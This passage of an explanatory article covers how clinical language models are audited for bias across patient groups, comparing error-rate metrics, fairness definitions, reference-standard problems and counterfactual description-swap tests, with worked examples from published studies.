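# Auditing clinical language models for bias: measuring errors across patient groups and across medical specialties

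## What is being audited, and what counts as an error

A clinical language model works on medical text. Some sort passages from patients' records into categories, while others answer questions, draft notes or recommend what to do next. An audit is a planned test of whether a model's errors or decisions differ between groups of patients or between clinical settings. Auditors use the term "subgroup" for patients who share an attribute such as race, sex, age, language or insurance, or a combination of these. They are concerned that a model trained on medical records can reproduce the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote them.

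### Two kinds of model

Encoder models turn a passage into a list of numbers, which a small added layer uses to assign the passage to a category. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in masked words in a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it learns one task from a smaller set of examples that people have labelled.

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, released ClinicalBERT, a version of Google's BERT model further pretrained on about 2 million hospital notes. All the notes came from the intensive care unit of one Boston hospital, which the researchers listed as a limitation because care practices differ greatly between institutions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, trained GatorTron on more than 90 billion words, including over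 82 billion from de-identified notes at University of Florida Health. GatorTron's versions range from 345 million to 8.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 110 million for ClinicalBERT.

Generative models produce text piece by piece. Users steer them with a prompt, which contains written instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, and does not change the model's parameters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely option. Near zero, the same question tends to get the same answer, and at higher settings the answers vary. Making answers more consistent does not necessarily make them better. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a test on Japanese descriptions of symptoms,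 found that near-deterministic settings made a model's answers more repeatable, but the model still underrated urgent cases.

Encoder models are small by current standards, but they are still used and audited. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines how demographic descriptors change the words that ClinicalBERT predicts in a note. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, compared encoder and generative models on emotionally charged wording in obstetric notes. The smallest GatorTron, an encoder model, scored 0.96 out of 1 after fine-tuning, while the best prompted model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.87. A small generative model did almost as well as GatorTron after fine-tuning, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the fine-tuning.

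An auditor can immediately mark a classifier's output right or wrong because it is one label from a fixed set. A generative model returns prose, which someone has to turn into a decision before anyone can score it.

### Where people use them

Auditors of generative models have studied triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, more closely than any other use. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, advises the public on how soon to see a clinician. Researchers are also testing language models on the triage that nurses do in hospitals. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes one such test on the records of 39,375 patients.

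Note drafting has spread furthest. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the vendor, report in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* that more than 4,800 Cleveland Clinic clinicians have used one across more than 3.5 million encounters. Drafting replies to patients' messages is at an earlier stage. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use.

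The remaining use is detecting stigmatizing language, which is wording in a record that conveys blame, doubt or contempt towards the patient. Here the software itself looks for bias, usually in what clinicians wrote, and it is often a fine-tuned encoder model.

### Counting errors in two groups

Suppose a model decides which emergency patients to escalate for urgent care, and each patient group has 100 people who need urgent care and 400 who do not.

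| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, escalated (true positives) | 90 | 70 |
| Urgent, not escalated (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Not urgent, escalated (false positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Not urgent, not escalated (true negatives) | 360 | 380 |
| False positive rate | 40/400 = 10% | 20/400 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 10/100 = 10% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Precision | 90/130 = 69% | 70/90 = 78% |
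| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 70/100 = 70% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom the model escalated anyway, and the false negative rate is the share of urgent patients whom it missed. Precision is the share of escalations that were right. Recall is the share of urgent patients the model found, so it always equals one minus the false negative rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

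F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model classifies 450 of the 500 patients in each group correctly, so its accuracy is the same for both, and F1 differs by only 0.04. Yet an urgent patient in group B is three times as likely to be missed as one in group A, while a non-urgent patient in group A is twice as likely to be escalated needlessly as one in group B. Many papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class (here "urgent" and "not urgent"), and on that measure the gap is even smaller, at 0.86 and 0.84. A single summary score can therefore hide the differences an audit is meant to find. Deciding which group the model treats worse also requires judging how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

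### What the answers are judged against

Filling in such a table requires knowing which patients were really urgent. The label or outcome used to decide this is called the reference standard, and it is often less reliable than the calculations based on it.

In American emergency departments, the usual label is a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, triage staff first assess whether a patient is physiologically stable and how likely they are to deteriorate, then separate stable patients by the resources their care will probably require. Under-triage means assigning a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. In *ENA Updates Emergency Severity Index Resources to Improve Patient Triage*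 (2023), the association acknowledged that research had found triage accuracy to vary widely. Because the nurse may have assigned the wrong level, using it to judge a model can count a correct answer as an error or miss a mistake that the model and nurse share.

Many audits take both their cases and their labels from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It includes diagnoses, orders, treatments and free-text notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database, reports that it covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations. The emergency department part is called MIMIC-IV-ED. Other researchers can repeat an audit because they can obtain the same records, but relying on MIMIC-IV means that much of the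 evidence comes from a single hospital.

Instead of real records, an audit can use vignettes, which are short patient cases written as test items. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios, each in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care. Three physicians, working from clinical guidelines, independently set the correct answer on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

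The physicians accepted either of two adjacent urgency levels for half of the vignettes. In those cases the system chose the less urgent level 60.8% of the time, and none of those choices counts as an error. Whether they should count depends on how cautious the system ought to be, which cannot be determined from a confusion table.

### Three places where an error can occur

In this literature, "false positive" and "false negative" can refer to mistakes in the clinical decision, in the output of a tool that flags biased wording, or in the audit's verdict. It helps to distinguish these three uses.

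In the clinical decision, a false negative is a sick patient whom the model sends home or tells to wait, and a false positive is a well patient whom it sends in for care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128. The emergency figure is based on only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The system did not under-triage any of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, in 128 responses.

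A tool that flags biased wording makes a false positive when it flags a harmless phrase and a false negative when it misses a demeaning one. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 listed terms. They found at least one term in 21.4% of the AI-drafted sections and in 24.0% of the same sections after clinicians had edited them. The most common term was "control", with 6,935 of the 19,877 matches in the drafts. Clinicians often write about control of blood pressure or blood sugar, so many of those matches are probably harmless. "Non-alcoholic", part of the name of a liver disease, was also on the list. The two percentages therefore measure how many sections contain a listed term, which is different from how many notes demean a patient.

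Landi and colleagues give some idea of how large the gap can be. They extracted short passages that each contained a word from a list of charged terms, both flattering and unflattering. Clinicians labelled 54% of the obstetric passages and 60% of those from MIMIC-IV as neutral. Word lists also miss contempt expressed without a listed word, and researchers who read only the matches cannot count those misses.

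An audit can also be wrong, either by finding bias in a fair model or by clearing a biased one. In the ChatGPT Health test, under-triage occurred in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. This could easily be a false negative, because the data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that this uncertainty rules out firm conclusions about equity, but they also describe the system as "showing resistance" to sociodemographic bias, which is a stronger claim than such a wide interval can support.

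An auditor can make the opposite mistake and see bias where there is none. In one version of the diabetic emergency, the system under-triaged the patient in 4 of 8 responses when the patient was Black and in 1 of 8 when the patient was white. With so few responses, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if race made no difference, by a simple exact test. An auditor can also mistake appropriate differences in care for bias, because some patient attributes matter clinically. Sex, for instance, can affect how a disease presents.

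Errors at one level can cause errors at another. For example, a tool might wrongly flag the word "control" as stigmatizing when it refers to diabetes. If one group of patients has more diabetes, an audit that relies on the tool will find that clinicians stigmatize that group more, whether or not they do.

### From one risk score to hundreds of audits

Audits of health algorithms became common after 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a commercial risk score underestimated the needs of Black patients. The score used the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to receive the same score. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (2025) credits the finding with helping to turn AI fairness into a formal field of study. The finding also shows that an audit's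 result depends on its reference standard, since comparing the score with actual spending could have revealed little wrong with it.

Tests of language models have multiplied since, but most still don't assess bias. In *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026) found 278 studies up to June 2025 that explicitly assessed bias, roughly a quarter of the total, and 757 otherwise eligible studies that did not.

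Studies that look for bias usually report finding it. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 of the 24 studies it reviewed (91.7%) found bias. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The review's own summary table lists four studies with no significant or only minimal bias, which is hard to reconcile with 22 out of 24. Several of the studies have little to do with patient care and cover topics such as recommendation letters, advice to students and the adjectives that Spanish language models attach to women. Another used a language model to extract seizure outcomes from records and found worse outcomes among patients with public insurance, which is evidence about the patients' circumstances more than about errors by the model.

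A count of studies "finding bias" gives a tiny difference the same weight as a dangerous one, and it does not record which group came off worse or whether anyone was harmed. It also depends on what gets published, as Omar and colleagues warn. Nor can it show how biased models are in daily use. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) calls bias "pervasive" based on 38 studies, none of which directly assessed bias arising in deployment.

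Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on its method. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites triage audits in which swapping the patient's gender often changed a model's decision, and another, based on patient outcomes, that found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history but not to race. Some auditors compare error rates and call a model biased if it misses or wrongly flags patients in one group more often than in another. Others use counterfactual pairs, changing only the description of the patient and counting how often the decision changes too. Others compare the model's answers with what happened to the patients. Still others would test each specialty separately because, they argue, a word can be neutral in one department and insulting in another.

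## The case for comparing error rates between patient groups

A clinical tool harms patients mainly through its mistakes, so a direct way to judge its fairness is to see which patients they affect. To do this, auditors run the model on real records, compare its answers with the reference standard, and report false positive and false negative rates separately for each group. In the earlier triage example, urgent patients in group B faced three times group A's risk of a dangerous wait, regardless of the model's average accuracy or the cause of the gap.

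An auditor can compare error rates without knowing how the model works, using only its answers, the labels and each patient's group. Real records also contain features that invented cases tend to leave out. For example, notes about one group may be shorter or based on conversations through an interpreter. A model that is not given a patient's race can still make more mistakes about Black patients because of how clinicians write about them, and an audit of error rates will count those mistakes.

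### Definitions of equal treatment

To state the possible goals exactly, let Y be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, Ŷ be the model's decision (1 for a flag), R be the risk score behind that decision, and A be the patient's group.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds requires it to flag the same share of the patients who have the condition, and the same share of those who do not:

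P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The requirement for y = 1 makes false negative rates equal across patient groups, and the requirement for y = 0 does the same for false positive rates. Some auditors use only the first requirement, which is called "equal opportunity".

Within-group calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

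Among patients with a score of 0.2, 20% in each group should have the condition. Predictive parity, a related but simpler criterion, requires flags to have the same precision in each group.

Demographic parity takes no account of who is actually ill, which makes it a poor fit for most clinical tasks. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 to find patients who had injected drugs in 859 discharge summaries from a Sydney hospital. Their results imply that the model flagged about 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 12% of non-Indigenous patients. (The paper's text reverses this comparison because its demographic parity column gives the share of patients the model did not flag.) A clinician who read the same summaries identified 46% and 15%, respectively. The model's rates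 were close to the clinician's in both groups but far from demographic parity. It could achieve parity only by missing many Indigenous patients or wrongly flagging many non-Indigenous ones.

### Why the definitions conflict

When a condition is more common in one group than in another, no realistic model can have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision across both groups at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in 2017 with a short identity.

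Take a group of N patients, of whom a share p have the condition. With a false negative rate of FNR, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. If its flags have precision PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision), each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Dividing the false positives by the N × (1 − p) patients without the condition gives the false positive rate:

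FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two patient groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ, regardless of how the model works.

Suppose prevalence is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in another, and the model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both. Among 1,000 patients in the first group, 300 have the condition. The model finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 0.23. Among 1,000 patients in the second group, 100 have the condition. The model finds 80 of them and wrongly flags about 53 of the other 900, a false positive rate of about 0.06. An auditor who compared only precision and false negative rates would pass this model, even though patients without the condition are nearly four times as likely to be wrongly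 flagged in the first group. When precision and false negative rates are equal across groups, false positive rates can be equal only if prevalence is also equal, the model never raises a false alarm, or it misses every patient who has the condition.

Calibration has the same problem as precision, although it covers the whole range of scores and not just the flags above a cutoff. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's prevalence, p. Equalized odds at every cutoff would also require the score to have the same average, m₁, among ill patients in both groups and the same average, m₀, among healthy patients in both groups. If prevalence differs between the groups, p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p must then hold for two values of p, which is possible only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, meaning the score is perfect.

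*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* (2022) describes a classifier that flags substance misuse from hospital notes. Its false negative and false positive rates were similar for Black and white patients, but 29% of its flags on Black patients were wrong, compared with 22% for white patients. This could be because substance misuse was less common among the Black patients. Or the false positive rates, which were all 3% or less, may have differed slightly, but enough to change the share of flags that were wrong.

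So an auditor has to choose, and the choice should follow from what a flag does to the patient. Where a flag brings help, a miss is the main harm and false negative rates matter most. Where it brings suspicion, as a flag for drug misuse can, false positives and precision deserve at least as much attention. (Where to set the cutoff is a related decision about the cost of each error.)

### What audits of clinical text have found

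Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) carried out an early audit of this kind in *Hurtful Words*. They pretrained a BERT model on intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and used it for 57 yes-or-no prediction tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital, and the other 56 were to predict diagnoses from either all of a patient's notes or the first note alone. For each task, they measured the gaps between groups in recall, the share of patients flagged (the parity gap) and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. They counted the tasks in which each gap was statistically significant. The table gives the percentage of those tasks in which the named group had the higher figure.

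| Group, compared with others | Recall gap | Parity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 tasks (62%) | 25 (36%) | 20 (80%) |
| English speakers | 7 (29%) | 17 (12%) | 9 (89%) |
| Black patients | 5 (20%) | 18 (72%) | 11 (18%) |
| Hispanic patients | 7 (0%) | 18 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| Medicare patients | 33 (85%) | 51 (92%) | 48 (6%) |
| Medicaid patients | 20 (20%) | 31 (19%) | 30 (83%) |

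Zhang and colleagues emphasize recall because they consider a missed diagnosis usually worse than a false alarm, and they conclude that the gaps tend to favor the majority group. But they found far more gaps by insurance than by race or sex, and the Medicare gaps in recall and specificity mostly point in opposite directions. The model flagged Medicare patients more often, so it caught more of their illnesses but also raised more false alarms. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who have more of these diseases, and the classifier received each patient's age as an input. Much of the pattern may therefore result from the conflict between definitions of fairness.

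The results for Black patients are harder to explain that way, because recall and specificity were both usually lower. But only five of the recall gaps were significant, and about three in 57 would be significant by chance even if each came from a single fair comparison. Many of the gaps for ethnicity and insurance remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), Thompson and colleagues tested a model that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. They used 1,000 records from the model's original dataset and 53,974 from an external one. The model missed 32% of Black patients with opioid misuse and 17% of white patients with it. The Black patients it missed also had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the white patients it missed, so the gap in harm was probably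 larger than the gap in error rates. Recalibrating the model after training removed the gap in missed cases with little change to the other error rates. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* (2026) describes such evaluations as still uncommon.

The cleanest evidence comes from de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details so that hospitals can share records. The right answers are not in dispute, because the auditors insert the names themselves. In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023) inserted names from 16 sets, varying by sex, race, popularity and decade, into 100 templates based on real discharge records. They ran nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all recognized white and Hispanic names more often than Black and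 Asian ones. On average, the tools did better with rare white names than with more common Asian names. Names that are also English words, such as "An" and "Cleveland", were among the hardest to recognize, but this overlap did not account for the racial gaps.

Fine-tuning one tool, NeuroNER, on clinical text with diverse names raised the share of names it found from 95.3% to 97.8% and reduced its average racial gap from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on the same text with only popular names made both figures worse.

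Another tool, Philter, had almost no racial gap, but it missed about a fifth of all names, and more than three quarters of what it removed was not a name. A tool can satisfy equalized odds by performing equally badly for every group, so readers need the error rates as well as the gaps, especially the rate for the worst-served group.

Larger models have not solved the problem. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared small fine-tuned models with prompted ones of about 70 billion parameters. Performance fell substantially when the names, addresses and other identifiers came from other cultures, including Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali ones. Small models trained on a limited number of such examples outperformed the large ones, which contradicts an earlier suggestion that large models would generalize better without special training.

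Fine-tuned models are not always fairer than prompted ones. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tested detectors of stigmatizing language on sentences from MIMIC-IV. The best fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.931, against 0.901 for the best prompted model with 32 labelled examples. But the fine-tuned models generally had larger gaps in error rates by sex, age and race than models given fewer examples or none. They may have learned more of the patterns specific to one hospital's notes, but the comparison does not establish that.

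For newer general-purpose models, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) reports ten significant differences in accuracy between racial groups. Accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of them and higher in one. Six of the ten came from tests on images, two each for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and were fairly small. Among female patients, GPT-5's odds of a correct answer were 10% lower for Black patients than for white patients, with an interval that reached zero difference. The researchers found no significant racial gap when they prompted the models to reason step by step.

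### Small groups

An audit by group divides its data many times over, and the precision of a miss rate depends only on the patients who truly have the condition. Suppose a group contains 50 true cases and the model misses 20% of them. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = 0.20 ± 0.11

The real miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 246 true cases, or roughly 2,460 patients if one in ten has the condition. Estimates become much less precise when patients are grouped by several characteristics at once. Splitting 500 true cases evenly by four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands leaves about 21 in each subgroup, with a margin of 17 points either way.

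In the Sydney study, Llama 3.3 found 88% of the people under 52 who had injected drugs but 54% of those aged 52 or over. The older group had 28 true cases, so the interval for its rate is wide (33% to 71%), but the gap is still too large to be explained by chance alone. Of the model's 27 misses, 17 involved past rather than current injecting, and older patients may be more likely to have such a history. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues judged fairness by the "80% rule", which requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of another's. The age gap fails that test, but the rule can be lenient when applied to recall. Two groups with recall of 95% and 80% would pass, even though the model misses four times the share of cases in the second group.

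Small samples hide gaps between groups more often than they create them. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a non-text model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. It detected 83% of events in white children and 57% in Black children. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), and the paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". But a 26-point gap that narrowly misses significance is a reason to collect more data. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) tested Llama models on clinical notes. One of its test sets had two Black participants and one Asian participant, and the paper rightly calls its comparison exploratory.

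Small samples also limit what an auditor can conclude about a remedy. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) gave a detector of stigmatizing language separate cutoffs for gender-expansive patients (those whose gender does not fit within the male/female binary) and for others. The gap in false positive rates between the two groups fell from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, with little change in accuracy. The full dataset had 754 notes, and the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 151. A test set that size would contain only about 28 gender-expansive patients' notes without stigmatizing language, so classifying one of them differently would change that group's false positive rate by 3 or 4 points.

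A detector that satisfies equalized odds can still be less reliable when it flags notes from one group than from another. In their data, annotators found stigmatizing language in 62% of the gender-expansive notes and 26% of the others. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups, about 90% of a detector's flags would be correct in the first group and 65% in the second.

### Who chooses the groups

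An audit can find gaps only between the groups it compares. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% used demographic categories, chiefly sex and race. Only 8% looked at insurance, the category with the most gaps in "Hurtful Words". The researchers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's hospitals were considering. When asked who might be harmed, the interviewees named eleven more groups, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness.

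Whether an audit compares patient groups often depends on what patient data is available. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) could not compare groups because the bodies controlling the data did not allow notes to be linked to patient identifiers. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (2024) used a cancer registry that had no record of ethnicity, so it guessed ethnicity from patients' names with software built on the US census, Florida voter records and Wikipedia. If that software guesses wrongly more often for some groups, the comparison will be less reliable.

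Racial categories vary even within one country. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 different schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the US census. They also cite work in which small changes of definition doubled the measured disparity. Categories used in one country may not apply in another. Caste can matter in South Asia, and language or rural residence in parts of Africa, but American audits seldom record them. The Sydney team compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients, a division that suits Australia but would mean little in most European hospitals. Passing an American audit by race therefore doesn't show that a model would pass an equivalent audit elsewhere.

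### When the labels are biased

Measured error rates are only as accurate as the reference standard. If 100 patients in a group have a disease, clinicians diagnosed 80 of them, and those diagnoses are the reference standard, a model that reproduces them exactly will have a measured miss rate of zero and a true miss rate of 20%. A model that also finds the other 20 patients will appear to make 20 false positives. If clinicians overlook the disease more often in one group, a model that does the same can score better in the audit than one that finds the missed cases. This risk applies to the nurse-assigned triage levels in MIMIC-IV-ED, which *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes as prone to mistakes.

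Reviewing the cases where a classifier and the reference standard disagree can correct some of the standard's errors. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (2021) used patients' self-reports as the reference standard. The classifier produced 1,081 apparent false positives, people it flagged whose screening had been negative. A reviewer read their charts and judged that 49% of them probably did misuse opioids. But the review covered only disagreements, so it could not find patients whom both the classifier and the screening had missed, as could happen if the two shared a bias. An auditor should therefore also review a random sample of the agreements from each patient group.

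I think this objection weakens the method without defeating it.

### When the groups have different illnesses

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even with perfect labels and unlimited data, error rates can differ between groups because some groups contain more patients who are hard to classify. Suppose a model misses 5% of true cases with textbook symptoms and 40% of those with vague symptoms, regardless of group. If 80% of the true cases in group A have textbook symptoms, the model misses 12% of that group's cases. If only 40% do in group B, it misses 26%. An audit would find a gap of 14 percentage points, even though the model is equally likely to miss patients with the same kind of symptoms in either group.

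Pfohl and colleagues' remedy is to compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The auditor gives more weight to patients who resemble the group's members until the mix of cases matches, then subtracts the population's weighted performance from the group's. In the example, the result would be zero. They tested the method on simulated data and US census data, but not on clinical text. In the census data, recorded characteristics accounted for more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

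The adjusted figure can also mislead. A model may do badly on vague symptoms because its developers gave it too few examples of them, and reweighting would hide that failure in the comparison. Choosing what to adjust for also requires a judgement about causes. If clinicians write shorter notes about one group because they ask its members fewer questions, adjusting for note length would remove part of the bias the audit was meant to detect.

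Defenders of error-rate audits can reply that vague symptoms do not make a missed patient in group B any safer. The raw gap measures how unequally the tool serves people, and the adjusted gap helps locate the cause, so an auditor has reason to publish both. An auditor cannot tell from either figure whether the model would have answered differently if the same note had described a patient of another race.

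## The case for changing only the patient's description

Auditors can run an experiment to test whether the description of the patient affects a model's answers. They give the model many counterfactual pairs, in which the two versions of a case differ only in how they describe the patient. If the answers differ systematically between the versions, the description must be the cause.

This design avoids some of the difficulties of comparing error rates. Each case is its own control, so the result does not depend on whether one group has more patients with vague symptoms. The auditor also does not need a reference standard, because a model that gives two versions of the same case different urgency levels is inconsistent, whichever level is right. Small groups are less of a problem too, since an auditor can write as many versions about Indigenous patients as about white ones.

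### From a record to a ratio

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used the method to test for gender bias in emergency triage. They built 9,368 vignettes from MIMIC-IV-ED records, each giving the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The records are de-identified, so Young and Matthews added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race.

They then excluded 22 cases that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints. For each of the other 9,346, they wrote a second version with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same race. The exclusions covered complaints but apparently not medications, so a few of the male versions may list contraceptive pills. Finally, they gave both versions to each model with the same instructions, at a temperature of zero, and asked for an ESI level.

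Two measures summarize the results:

Flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

Directional ratio = pairs that rate the woman less urgent / pairs that rate the man less urgent

Suppose a model gives the man and the woman different urgency ratings in 120 of 1,000 pairs, rating the woman less urgent in 80 and the man in 40. The flip rate is 12% and the directional ratio is 2. Random variation in the model's answers raises the flip rate, but it should affect men and women equally, so it pulls the ratio towards 1. The ratio is therefore better evidence of bias than the flip rate, provided there are enough flips. With only 100 flips, chance alone could easily produce a ratio from about 0.67 to 1.5.

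Neither measure gives the size of the disadvantage. For that, an auditor can subtract the 40 from the 80 and divide by the number of pairs, which shows that the model rates women less urgent in a net 4% of cases. If f is the flip rate and r is the directional ratio, the general formula is:

Net difference = f × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

### Why a word swap is weaker than counterfactual fairness

Audits of this kind usually cite Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed "counterfactual fairness" in 2017. In their sense, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In the notation used earlier, with X for the rest of the record:

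P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A←a′ means supposing the patient had belonged to group a′, with all the consequences that would have followed. Suppose doctors once dismissed a woman's chest pain as anxiety, so her record lists an anxiety disorder and no heart medication. If she had been a man, they might have found the heart disease, and the record would look different. An auditor who only replaces "female" with "male" produces a record of a man with the same misleading history. A model that gives both versions the same low urgency passes the test, even though the woman is still worse off because of her sex.

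McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, argue that auditors can test this counterfactual directly with a language model, although nobody can observe it for a human patient. But the direct test measures only the model's sensitivity to the description. Testing Kusner's condition would require a causal model of how sex or race shapes a medical record, and experts could reasonably disagree about what that model should contain. Much of the appeal of a swap is that it needs no causal model, but passing a swap test shows only that the words themselves made no difference.

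McCalla and colleagues also point out that swapping the patient's description can show that the description changed the model's answer, but not why.

### When descriptions matter most

The largest study of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, led by Mahmud Omar, who also led the review of 24 studies described earlier. His team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied details such as race, gender, sexual orientation, income and housing, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. The models recommended advanced scans such as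 CT and MRI far more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low-income.

The study's most striking figure is that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, but secondary accounts disagree about the baseline. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares the rate with that for other groups, while the trade publication TechTarget compares it with what was clinically indicated. TechTarget's version is a claim about unnecessary care, so it depends on a judgement about what the patients needed.

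An earlier and smaller version of the study shows how much the effect depends on the decision. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 cases written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared 23 labelled versions of each case with an unlabelled one. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences, of about 3%, in whether they judged the patient urgent. All nine showed significant differences in whether they recommended a mental health assessment, and GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for unhoused patients than for unlabelled ones.

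Many of these differences gave marginalized patients more care, which makes the harm harder to judge. An unnecessary psychiatric assessment can be intrusive and stigmatizing, but a doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. Because labels such as housing status carry some practical information, a changed answer isn't always biased.

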